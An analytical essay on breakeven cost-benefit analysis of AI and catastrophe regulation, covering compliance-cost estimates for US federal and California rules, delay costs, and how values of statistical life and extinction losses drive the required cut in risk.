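In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a reporting rule for anyone who trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a sufficiently powerful computing cluster (Federal Register 2024). Each quarter, a company would report its plans for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer questions about its security, the ownership of its model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and its red-team tests, in which testers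 look for flaws and dangerous behavior.

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It gave no dollar figure and didn't explain where the 5,000 came from. Federal law requires agencies to estimate paperwork this way, but the estimate covers only time spent on reporting. BIS described the benefits without quantifying them, saying the government would learn which models defense suppliers could rely on and which dangerous capabilities it had to prepare for. It did no breakeven calculation. The rule was far too small to need a full impact analysis, since 5,000 hours would reach the $100 million threshold only if each hour cost $20,000.

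Rinehart (2025) collected the objections in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told a trade publication that the rule might cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

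The highest wage California used in a similar estimate was $100.61 an hour, for lawyers. At that rate, BIS's 5,000 hours would cost about $500,000 a year. If 15 companies each spent what Wan suggested, the total would be $8.6 million to $12.2 million. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, but even $12.2 million is small compared with the cost of training a single model of this size, which was roughly $100 million when policy researchers proposed the 10^26 threshold in 2023. The dispute over hours therefore matters little to whether such a rule would break even. Product delays or exposed secrets could matter much more, and a count of hours includes neither. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

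### California's estimate for automated decisions

California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment for its most expensive regulations. Unlike a fiscal note, the assessment covers costs to businesses, and state law requires it to address benefits too. The state commissioned one for new rules under its Consumer Privacy Act, which would make businesses assess the risks of how they use personal data and let people opt out when software makes significant decisions about them, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. The rules have little to do with frontier models, but the assessment is an example of how officials build a cost estimate for an AI rule.

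For the risk assessments, the economists talked to people in the industry and settled on 120 hours per business in the first year. They multiplied this by $56.40 an hour, which is the plain average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers:

120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per business

The Consumer Privacy Act covered 52,326 businesses, but the economists didn't know how many would have to do a risk assessment. They calculated the total cost for a quarter, a half and all of them, then averaged the three results. This is the same as assuming that 58 percent are affected, and it gives $207 million. For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time at $91.14 an hour, based on their own judgment, and the same method gives $835 million. They assumed that the yearly cost after that would be 15 to 30 percent of the first year's.

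| Part of the rules | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |

*Official estimates, as Rinehart reports them.*

Rinehart objects to the averaging and prefers to assume that all 52,326 businesses will have to comply. That number works better as an upper bound. It seems too high for the risk assessments, which the rules require only of businesses whose use of data poses a significant risk to privacy, such as businesses that sell data. His point about wages is stronger. Small businesses may have to hire consultants, and at $148 an hour a risk assessment would cost $17,760.

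Rinehart also adds up ten years of costs, discounted at 2 percent a year, but the totals that can be recalculated from the post's figures are about ten times too high. The post values the official estimate for risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. A first year at $207 million and nine more at $31 million to $62 million come to between $486 million and $765 million before discounting, and the correct present value is about $450 million to $700 million. The most extreme total, $210 billion for the rules on automated decisions at market rates, should be about $21 billion. The hours and the first-year costs are unaffected. Anyone who put one of the ten-year totals into a breakeven formula would require ten times as much benefit as the rule needs.

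Even the corrected totals can't be carried over to frontier AI. The privacy rules cost each business a modest amount, and the total is large because tens of thousands of businesses pay it, whereas BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. Coverage also depends on the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds, so it can reach developers that the state laws leave out.

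The official figures on AI rules so far therefore measure quite different things:

| Document | Costs it counts | Figure | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting proposal, 2024 | Companies' paperwork | 5,000 hours a year | In words only |
| Fiscal analysis of SB 53, 2025 | State spending | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year for the Department of Justice; $2.5 million for CalCompute planning | None |
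| Proposed budget for SB 53, 2026 | State spending | $2.8 million, then $2.7 million a year | None |
| Impact assessment of California's privacy rules | Businesses' direct costs | $3.4 billion in the first year | Required by state law |

None of the three documents on frontier AI calculates a breakeven value, and neither does Rinehart's post. Rinehart covers only costs but grants that the benefits might justify them.

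### Official hours against three language models

Rinehart suspected that officials underestimate how long compliance takes, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at affected companies and estimate how many hours complying with each rule would take.

| Rule | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
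| Risk assessments, later years | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Commerce reporting, first year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

*Hours per business, from Rinehart.*

Rinehart's conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources" doesn't match the table's first-year figures. ChatGPT's first-year estimates were lower than the official one for the Commerce rule, mostly lower for automated decisions, and both above and below it for risk assessments. The three models' estimates agree much more closely for later years of the California rules, and all are higher than the state's estimates of the work required. That is a good reason to ask the state's economists why they assumed the work would fall by 70 to 85 percent after the first year.

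The comparison can't show that the official numbers are wrong, because nobody knows the true number of hours. The models' estimates may simply reflect what companies and consultants have written about compliance, and both have reasons to describe it as burdensome. Asking a model to play a compliance officer may push its estimate further in the same direction. The estimates also differ between models, with Claude's figure for the Commerce rule four times ChatGPT's. Rinehart took the idea from a study by Park and colleagues in which language models simulated 1,052 real people. Those researchers interviewed the people first and then measured how well the models reproduced their attitudes and behavior, but Rinehart did neither. A better test would ask the models about older rules for which someone has since recorded the actual hours.

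Rinehart calculated the table's official figure for the Commerce rule, 333 hours per company, by dividing BIS's total of 5,000 hours by 15, the most companies that BIS thought the rule might cover. With five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

The dollar comparison exaggerates the gap as well. Rinehart finds that Claude and Grok put the ten-year cost of risk assessments about ten times as high as the state did. But he applied the models' hours to all 52,326 businesses, and compared the result with an official total that assumes 58 percent of them. With the same number of businesses on both sides, the models' total is about six times the official one. (The tenfold error in the ten-year totals affects both sides, so it cancels out.)

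Official paperwork estimates can still be poor. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which Rinehart cites, looked at 200 of them and found that 76 didn't convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, multiplying official figures by a standard correction would not fix them.

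### Products that arrive late or never

Compliance cost leaves out what users and developers lose when a rule delays a product or keeps it off the market. O'Keefe and Frazier count this loss as part of a regulation's opportunity cost, along with the returns a company would have earned by putting its money and engineers into other work instead of compliance. They think opportunity costs are harder to observe than compliance costs but may be much larger over time, because growth compounds.

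Even a short delay can account for most of C. If a new model would be worth $2 billion a year more to its users and developer than the model it replaces, a month's delay costs about $167 million. That is nearly 14 times the highest total for the Commerce rule and about 60 times what California plans to spend on SB 53 in a year.

The cost estimate depends heavily on choices that a reader may not notice. An analyst might mistakenly use the new model's whole value, say $10 billion a year, instead of its improvement over the old one, which would make a month's delay appear to cost $833 million. Counting all of the developer's lost sales is also a mistake, because some of those customers will buy from a competitor, and those sales are a transfer between companies. The estimate also depends greatly on whether the law delays one model by a month or every model that follows.

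Analysts should base the length of the delay on a specific duty in the law. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish its transparency report before deploying a new model, which delays deployment only if the report is the last thing to be finished. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases could have kept a model off the market indefinitely, so an analyst has no basis for assuming the same delay for both.

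Better evidence comes from rules already in force. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which found that the law drove about a third of available apps from Google's app store. Consumer surplus in the app market (what apps are worth to users beyond what they pay) also fell by about a third. This is serious evidence that regulation can destroy products people value. But the privacy law applied to app makers of every size, and a small developer may drop an app if obeying the law costs more than the app earns. A company that has spent $100 million or more training a model is very unlikely to abandon it over reports that cost a few million dollars. The finding would be more relevant to a law that set expensive safety standards or reached small companies.

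Some estimates start from economic growth instead, and they are extremely sensitive to the assumed effect on growth. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, a law that slowed growth by 0.01 percentage points a year would reduce yearly output by about $60 billion after 20 years, more than any compliance cost discussed here. No one could detect so small an effect in the growth statistics, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the law has that effect.

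Other losses belong in D, the unpriced costs. For example, many opponents of AI regulation worry that it would make the United States lose its lead over China. O'Keefe and Frazier take this concern seriously but point out that China regulates its AI industry too.

### What a second state law adds

Companies often complain about following different laws in different states. The cost a second state's law adds is the cost of obeying both laws minus the cost of obeying only one. Adding up separate estimates for each state overstates this cost, because a developer doesn't write its risk framework from scratch for every state.

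A developer covered by both California's and New York's rules can use some of the same work to comply with each. After an ordinary safety incident, it has 15 days to report to California but only 72 hours to report to New York, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. It can meet both deadlines by preparing every report within 72 hours. It then pays for faster work and a second filing, but investigates the incident only once. New York's final amendments also aligned some key definitions with California's, which makes documents easier to reuse. The statement of ownership adds a small task.

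Conflicting state laws could be very expensive for a developer. If one state required it to publish something that another state made it keep secret, the developer might have to build separate products or leave one of the markets. An estimate that includes this cost should name the conflicting provisions. The number of AI bills that states are considering is a poor guide to cost, since most bills never become law and many that do have nothing to do with frontier models.

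The estimate also depends on which law the analyst assigns the overlapping requirements to. If California's law comes first, New York's RAISE Act adds little cost and little benefit, because developers are already publishing most of the same information. An analyst who assesses the RAISE Act on its own would overstate both.

### If AI does the compliance work

All of these estimates assume that people do the paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate over AI regulation, argue that AI systems will increasingly do it, which would make any given rule cheaper to comply with over time.

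They argue that AI companies are building agents that can do a growing range of computer tasks, and that much of the work AI laws require consists of such tasks. An agent could test another model for dangerous abilities, monitor it for incidents, draft a transparency report, track changes in the law and answer a regulator's questions. AI developers already use AI for some of their red-team testing. If the agents get better and cheaper, the cost of reaching a given level of safety falls.

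O'Keefe and Frazier also identify compliance costs that automation wouldn't reduce. An AI agent can't guard a data center, and some tests need human participants. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation can't shorten the wait. The law professor Paul Ohm has argued that automation will bring the cost of compliance close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of it to remain.

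Their case is convincing for administrative costs, so an estimate of C that repeats today's hours for ten years will probably be too high in the later years. Compliance with the Clean Power Plan, a federal climate rule from 2015, similarly turned out to be much cheaper than first estimated, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. But automation does least to reduce the costs of delay and lost products, which may be the largest. If a law costs $5 million a year in paperwork and $100 million in delay, automating all the paperwork lowers C by less than 5 percent.

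Automation also comes too late for a law that takes effect before the tools exist. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose "automatability triggers", clauses that keep a law from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would apply only to models that cost more than $10 million to train. Checking whether a model is that dangerous currently takes human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could do the job. The test would have to be wrong no more than 1 percent of the time in either direction, be available to every company on fair terms, and cost at most $10,000 per model. (All of these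 numbers are placeholders.)

Such a trigger is useful for breakeven analysis because it caps part of C before the law applies to anyone. In this example, however, it caps only the price of the test. A company whose model fails the test can't export the weights, and the trigger doesn't limit the earnings lost as a result. The proposal also ties the start of the law to the wrong event. It acknowledges that the dangerous ability may arrive before the automated test does, in which case the law would not yet be in force when it was needed. It also mentions that someone could use the test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. A trigger lowers the cost of regulating too early but raises the chance of regulating too late, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss the law is meant to prevent.

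## The loss figure when the harm could be a catastrophe or human extinction

When a rule might prevent the deaths of everyone in the country, the loss, L, becomes so large that the rule's cost hardly affects the result. About 340 million people live in the United States. At $13 million each, close to the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the loss is

340 million × $13 million = $4.4 quadrillion

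A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of this loss by

$1 billion ÷ $4.4 quadrillion = about 1 in 4.4 million

Almost any rule that reduces the risk at all would pass a breakeven test. A rule costing $1 trillion a year, about a thirtieth of American output, would have to cut the yearly risk by only 1 in 4,400 to break even. California plans to spend $2.8 million on SB 53 in the first year, and that spending would break even if the law cut the risk by 1 in 1.6 billion.

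Nobody can tell whether a rule lowers the risk of a disaster by 1 in 4.4 million or leaves it unchanged. The rule might also raise the risk slightly, for example by driving work to less careful companies, and an increase of 1 in 4.4 million would add $1 billion to the rule's cost. With a loss this large, supporters and opponents can each make their case by assuming a tiny change in risk, so the loss figure doesn't help officials tell good rules from useless ones.

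### Whether the value of a life can be multiplied this way

The country could never pay $4.4 quadrillion, which is about 150 years of American output, but the calculation doesn't require anyone to pay the total. For a $1 billion rule, it assumes only that each American would pay $2.94 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 4.4 million. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of judge and law professor Richard Posner's book on catastrophes, notes that consistent models of how people trade money against risk give a constant value per life once the individual risk is small enough, typically below about 1 in 1,000.

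Multiplying by the standard value of a statistical life fails when the risk to each person is large. A value of $13 million per life implies that everyone would pay $1.3 million to escape a 10 percent chance of death, but most people don't have that much money. Removing such a risk would still be worth a great deal, but the standard value can't be used to calculate how much.

It is harder to say whether preventing a death is worth the same when everyone else would die too. The standard figure comes from the wages of workers who expect their families and country to carry on if they die. Zeckhauser, in *Economics of Catastrophes*, points out that thousands of people die every day without anyone calling it a social catastrophe, and that catastrophes are distinctive because they come as "a big bundle". The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*,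 argues from risk aversion that losing N lives costs society at least N times as much as losing one. On that view, $4.4 quadrillion is too low. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that adding up individual lives reflects what societies are willing to pay to avoid extinction, and finds that they pay much less.

### Posner's inverse method

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner divides the amount actually spent each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. He calls this "inverse" cost-benefit analysis and treats the result as the yearly probability that the spending implies. If scientists think the disaster is much more likely than that, Posner concludes that society should spend more.

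He applied the method to several disasters in the book and in a lecture that Ronald Bailey, a science writer, covered in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*

| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills everyone | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million |
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million |
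| Plague that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Abrupt global warming | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |

*Spending and losses from Parson and Reason. The probabilities are spending divided by loss.*

Posner's figure for abrupt warming was 1 in 388,000. Parson traced it to an arithmetic error in the book that made the probability ten times too small. Posner repeated the figure in the lecture.

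The method gives its clearest result for the asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people. The estimated chance of such a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year, or 3,000 times the implied probability. Insurance Journal (2017) starts from the estimated probability instead and calculates an expected loss of $12 billion a year. Counting only American lives still gives a figure far above actual spending. According to Reason, Posner estimated that the average American should be willing to pay $3.50 a year for protection against asteroids, or about $1 billion nationwide.

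In the table, the loss from killing everyone is also, absurdly, a fifth of the loss from killing 1.5 billion people. Posner used $2 million per life for the smaller disaster but only $50,000 for the larger one, because he cut the value of a life a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million. He also doubled the number of deaths in the larger disaster to allow for future people. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. People already pay proportionally less to avoid a smaller risk, and Posner had no evidence that they also pay less per unit of risk.

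Posner's ratio is the breakeven value, C / L, but he compares it with the disaster's whole probability. He should compare it with the amount by which the spending lowers that probability, since spending pays for itself if the reduction is at least C / L. Parson gives two extreme cases. If nothing can be done about a disaster, the right amount to spend is zero, however likely the disaster is. If a cheap measure would eliminate the risk, society should spend far less than the expected loss.

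Between those extremes, Parson assumes that each 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability by *a* percent. The best level of spending, E, is then

E = a × p × L

with p as the risk that remains. Posner's comparison is exactly right only if *a* is 1. If it is 0.1, the best spending on the second asteroid is about $1.2 billion a year instead of $12 billion. That is still 300 times the actual $4 million, so Posner's conclusion survives for asteroids. A gap of only five or ten times would prove little.

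Bailey also disputed the spending figures. In the plague example, Posner counted only research and monitoring aimed directly at biological attack. Bailey would add intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary medical research, and guessed that the implied probability would then be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, those probabilities would imply spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the upper end is more than the US defense budget at the time. But he is right that counting spending narrowly makes any society look negligent.

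Chevalier runs the method in another direction, taking the probability as known and solving for the value of a life. The United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, on tracking and deflecting asteroids since 2015. If that halved a risk of 2.4 in a million a year, it cut the risk over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people this gives

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.74 million per life

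which is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that she compares it with. Her risk estimate includes asteroids big enough to destroy a city but not a country, and then treats them as killing all 340 million Americans. Counting only asteroids that might end civilization raises the result to about $1.2 million, still far below the standard value.

Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging very small probabilities. Both explanations fit the low spending, so it is weak evidence for lowering L. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

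### The collider and the limits of reassurance

Posner's fourth disaster was an accident at a particle accelerator. Around 2000, some people feared that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also calculated upper limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years, using the fact that similar collisions caused by cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon or large numbers of stars. The main limit from a group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, was 1 in 50 million. Brookhaven's group got limits from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions.

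Both groups at first described their limits as reassuring. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then 6 billion, which gives 120 expected deaths for a risk of 1 in 50 million and 60,000 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. He stresses that these are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high, and no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring descriptions.

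Kent also compared the limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which aims to keep yearly risks below one in a million for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. To keep expected deaths at the same level, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 1 in 10^15. He then roughly accounted for future people. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, and the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 10^22 a year.

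These thresholds ignore the experiment's benefits, as Kent partly concedes. Posner's calculation, which Parson sets out, includes them. In it, the collider produces benefits of $250 million a year for ten years and has a net value of $400 million before counting the risk. With a loss of $600 trillion, the collider breaks even at a yearly risk of about 1 in 13 million. CERN's limit of 1 in 500 million a year is well below that, while Brookhaven's weakest limit of 1 in a million is well above it.

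Parson notes that a more conventional value of life would make the loss 40 to 100 times as large. The breakeven risk then falls to between 1 in 520 million and 1 in 1.3 billion, and CERN's limit is no longer low enough to show that the risk is below breakeven. Similarly, an opponent can reject a regulation by showing that the baseline risk is below C / L, but as L grows, C / L falls below any limit that evidence could establish. The physicists could draw on 4.5 billion years of lunar history, but no comparable evidence exists for a disaster caused by a new technology.

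Some physicists and administrators proposed accepting any man-made extinction risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejects this test, arguing that one risk doesn't justify imposing another avoidable one.

### When the expected loss is infinite

L is supposed to be an average over disasters of every size, but such an average may not be finite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and the result is now known as the "dismal theorem".

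There have been few or no extreme events, so analysts can't tell from experience how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its severity increases. They have to allow for the possibility that it falls slowly, which gives their probability distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes quickly become so unlikely that analysts can ignore them.

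People also value money more when they have less of it. Under one common assumption, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. The table multiplies the value of an extra dollar by two sets of made-up probabilities.

| Share of consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Probability falls quickly | Product | Probability falls slowly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
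| 1/2 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.01% | 0.0064 | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.001% | 0.0026 | 0.125% | 0.32 |

In the fourth column the products shrink, so their total stays below 0.07 however many rows an analyst adds. In the last column the products double with each row, so the total grows without limit. With a fat tail in Weitzman's sense, the total is infinite even if people are only mildly averse to risk. An extra dollar in the future then has infinite expected value, because it might arrive in a world where people have almost nothing, and in principle society should give up almost everything today to secure it.

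If the loss is infinite, the breakeven value C / L is zero, so any rule that lowers the risk at all passes. So does a rule against any other unlimited disaster, or the repeal of a rule that might cause one. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, Bailey asks why nobody has applied the theorem to the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilization. The calculation gives no answer when the losses on both sides are infinite.

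The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that people don't behave as the theorem requires. According to Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?*, Nordhaus showed that the theorem implies a willingness to spend $10 trillion to avoid a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Dividing the spending by the probability gives a loss of $10^24, about ten million times the value of everyone on Earth at $13 million each. Actual spending on asteroids was then about $4 million a year.

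This is a good argument against taking the infinity literally, which Weitzman didn't do. He gets a finite answer by setting a limit based on what society would pay to lower the risk of civilization's extinction, much like a value of a statistical life for the whole of civilization. He admits that the results then depend heavily on this number, which is "presumably very big". In practice, his theorem means that for the worst disasters, the analyst's choice of limit determines L, and data on ordinary losses can't replace that choice.

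### A case that counts only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without counting infinite losses or future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population of at most 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. They propose a ten-year program of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the program to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

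That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 expected lives saved

At $7 million each, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes the program worth $517 billion to them.

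On these figures, the program breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.062 percentage points, or 0.077 if only Americans now alive count. Shulman and Thornley put the baseline risk at 1.85 percent a decade, so the program has to remove about 3 or 4 percent of that risk. People can argue about these numbers, unlike 1 in 4.4 million, because the program is expensive and Shulman and Thornley chose low values for almost everything else.

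The weak point is the claim that the program would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar" but don't estimate how much each measure would contribute. The program also combines very different measures. Of the $320 billion in costs they itemize, about $300 billion is for biological risks and at most $10 billion is for AI. Even if the program as a whole passes a cost-benefit test, that doesn't show that its AI part would, and it shows even less about rules for AI developers.

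### Jones's estimates for AI

The Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over 10 or 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income annually if the spending removed the whole risk.

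In the main case of Jones's model, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. The model places no value on future generations. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and 65 percent of runs gave at least 1 percent. A third gave zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

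In the paper's March 2025 version, the main result fails a breakeven check because the cost is almost four times the benefit. Jones puts consumption per person at $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs the average American about $88,000. That spending lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a typical person's remaining life ten years from now at $7.5 million, or about $6.8 million after discounting, so the lower risk is worth about $23,000.

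The cause appears to be a mismatch of time periods. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income, which makes life look ten times too valuable relative to spending. When both are in the same units, even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return only about 42 cents each, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

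Spending can still be justified after this correction, but only at a higher risk. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent, and spending 15.8 percent of GDP is right for a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The simulations use the same uncorrected equation, so their average spending of 8.1 percent of GDP is too high for the risks he assumed, which go up to only 2 percent.

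### Whose lives count

The choice of whom to count can change L more than any dispute over the value of one life. The table applies several choices to a rule that costs $1 billion.

| Lives counted | Value of each | Loss | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $13 million | $4.4 quadrillion | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 8.2 billion people | $2 million | $16 quadrillion | 1 in 16 million |
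| 8.2 billion people | $13 million | $107 quadrillion | 1 in 107 million |
| Kent's 10^17 future lives | $13 million | $1.3 × 10^24 | 1 in 1.3 quadrillion |

The second row uses Posner's $2 million per life. Economists usually estimate lower values in poorer countries because people there have less money to spend on safety. Chevalier notes that estimates for Europe are about half the American ones. Applying this practice worldwide gives a Bangladeshi's death a small fraction of the weight of an American's, which is hard to defend when one event would kill both.

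National governments have some reason to count only harm to their own citizens, since they are spending those citizens' money. But if every government does so, the world will spend too little on dangers that cross borders. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion program that cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the program would cost more than it is worth to Americans, but it would be worthwhile if several countries shared the bill. Chevalier's evidence on asteroids is discouraging about cost-sharing, since almost all the spending comes from the United States and Europe while everyone benefits. Counting foreigners does have a precedent in the Biden administration's estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide, which included harm to other countries.

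Counting future people raises L enormously only if the analyst doesn't discount their lives. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued forever, and each life counted 3 percent less for every year until its birth, all future people would together count as about 4.3 billion lives, roughly half the present population. Kent's undiscounted figure is more than ten million times the present population. Jones, in one version, counts only one future generation, as large as the present one and with twice as much life ahead of each person. Even that triples L and cuts the breakeven value to a third.

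Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base policy on the full weight of future generations. Doing so could justify extreme sacrifices, such as large cuts in health care and pensions, for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. Their argument is about what democracies will accept, and it leaves open whether future people matter. An analyst can respect both points by reporting the result for present citizens first, then showing separately how much it changes when the analysis includes people other than present citizens.

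### Keeping the loss figure under control

The simplest remedy is to cap L. If an agency capped it at ten years of American output, about $300 trillion, a $1 billion rule would have to lower the risk by at least 1 in 300,000 to break even. Any cap is arbitrary, but an agency can choose it before looking at a particular rule and apply it to every rule. The cap must not assign a worse disaster a lower loss than a smaller one, as Posner's did. Because a cap deliberately understates the worst losses, passing the breakeven test with one strengthens the case for a rule, but a rule that fails may still be worthwhile.

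Analysts can also report the breakeven value at several levels of loss. Shulman and Thornley do something like this for pandemics. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction. Analysts can judge whether this is plausible without estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. By contrast, a rule that breaks even only if the loss is $4.4 quadrillion depends entirely on a change in risk that nobody can observe.

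Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that judging each catastrophe separately can mislead, because it may not be worth averting all of them even if averting any single one would be worth its cost. Rules against the same disaster should also be judged together, and officials should add up the reductions in risk that supporters claim for them. If supporters of five AI rules claim that each lowers a 1 percent risk by 0.3 points, the total is 1.5 points, which is more than the whole risk, so the claims can't all be right as stated. Each rule might instead remove 30 percent of the risk left by the others, but the five together would then lower the risk by only 0.83 points.

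This test catches inflated claims, but a rule that claims only its breakeven reduction in risk will usually pass. At a loss of $4.4 quadrillion, 30,000 rules costing $1 billion a year each would break even if together they lowered the yearly risk by only 0.7 percentage points. If the risk were 1 percent, they would all pass the test, yet together they would cost as much each year as the United States produces. Officials therefore also have to add up the costs of the rules.

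## The risk-reduction figure in rules against terrorism, cyberattack, nuclear accidents and financial crises

US agencies have calculated breakeven values for terrorism rules using losses that range from under $1 billion to about $3.5 billion per attack. With losses of that size, the required cut in risk is large enough that people can argue about whether the rule can achieve it, unlike in calculations about human extinction, which use losses in the quadrillions. Agencies have written much less about whether their rules can achieve the required cut than about what the rules cost.

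In one of two stylised cases that Sunstein based closely on real practice, an agency concludes that spending $900 million on airport scanners is justified even if the chance of averting an attack is very small, and offers only rough numbers in support. If an attack cost $3.47 billion, the average loss that the Coast Guard used for a port security rule in 2013, the scanners would need about a one-in-four chance of preventing an attack over their working lifetime to break even, which is not very small. The agency also leaves out the privacy that passengers lose when scanners show images of their bodies.

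The other case is a financial stability rule that costs $600 million a year. The agency describes what a crisis would cost, states how far the rule must lower the risk, and explains why the rule would contribute to that reduction. If a crisis would cost $1 trillion, the rule must lower the annual risk by 0.06 percentage points to break even. This analysis is better because critics can dispute the number and check the mechanism. The real terrorism rules in Sunstein's appendix mostly have only the number.

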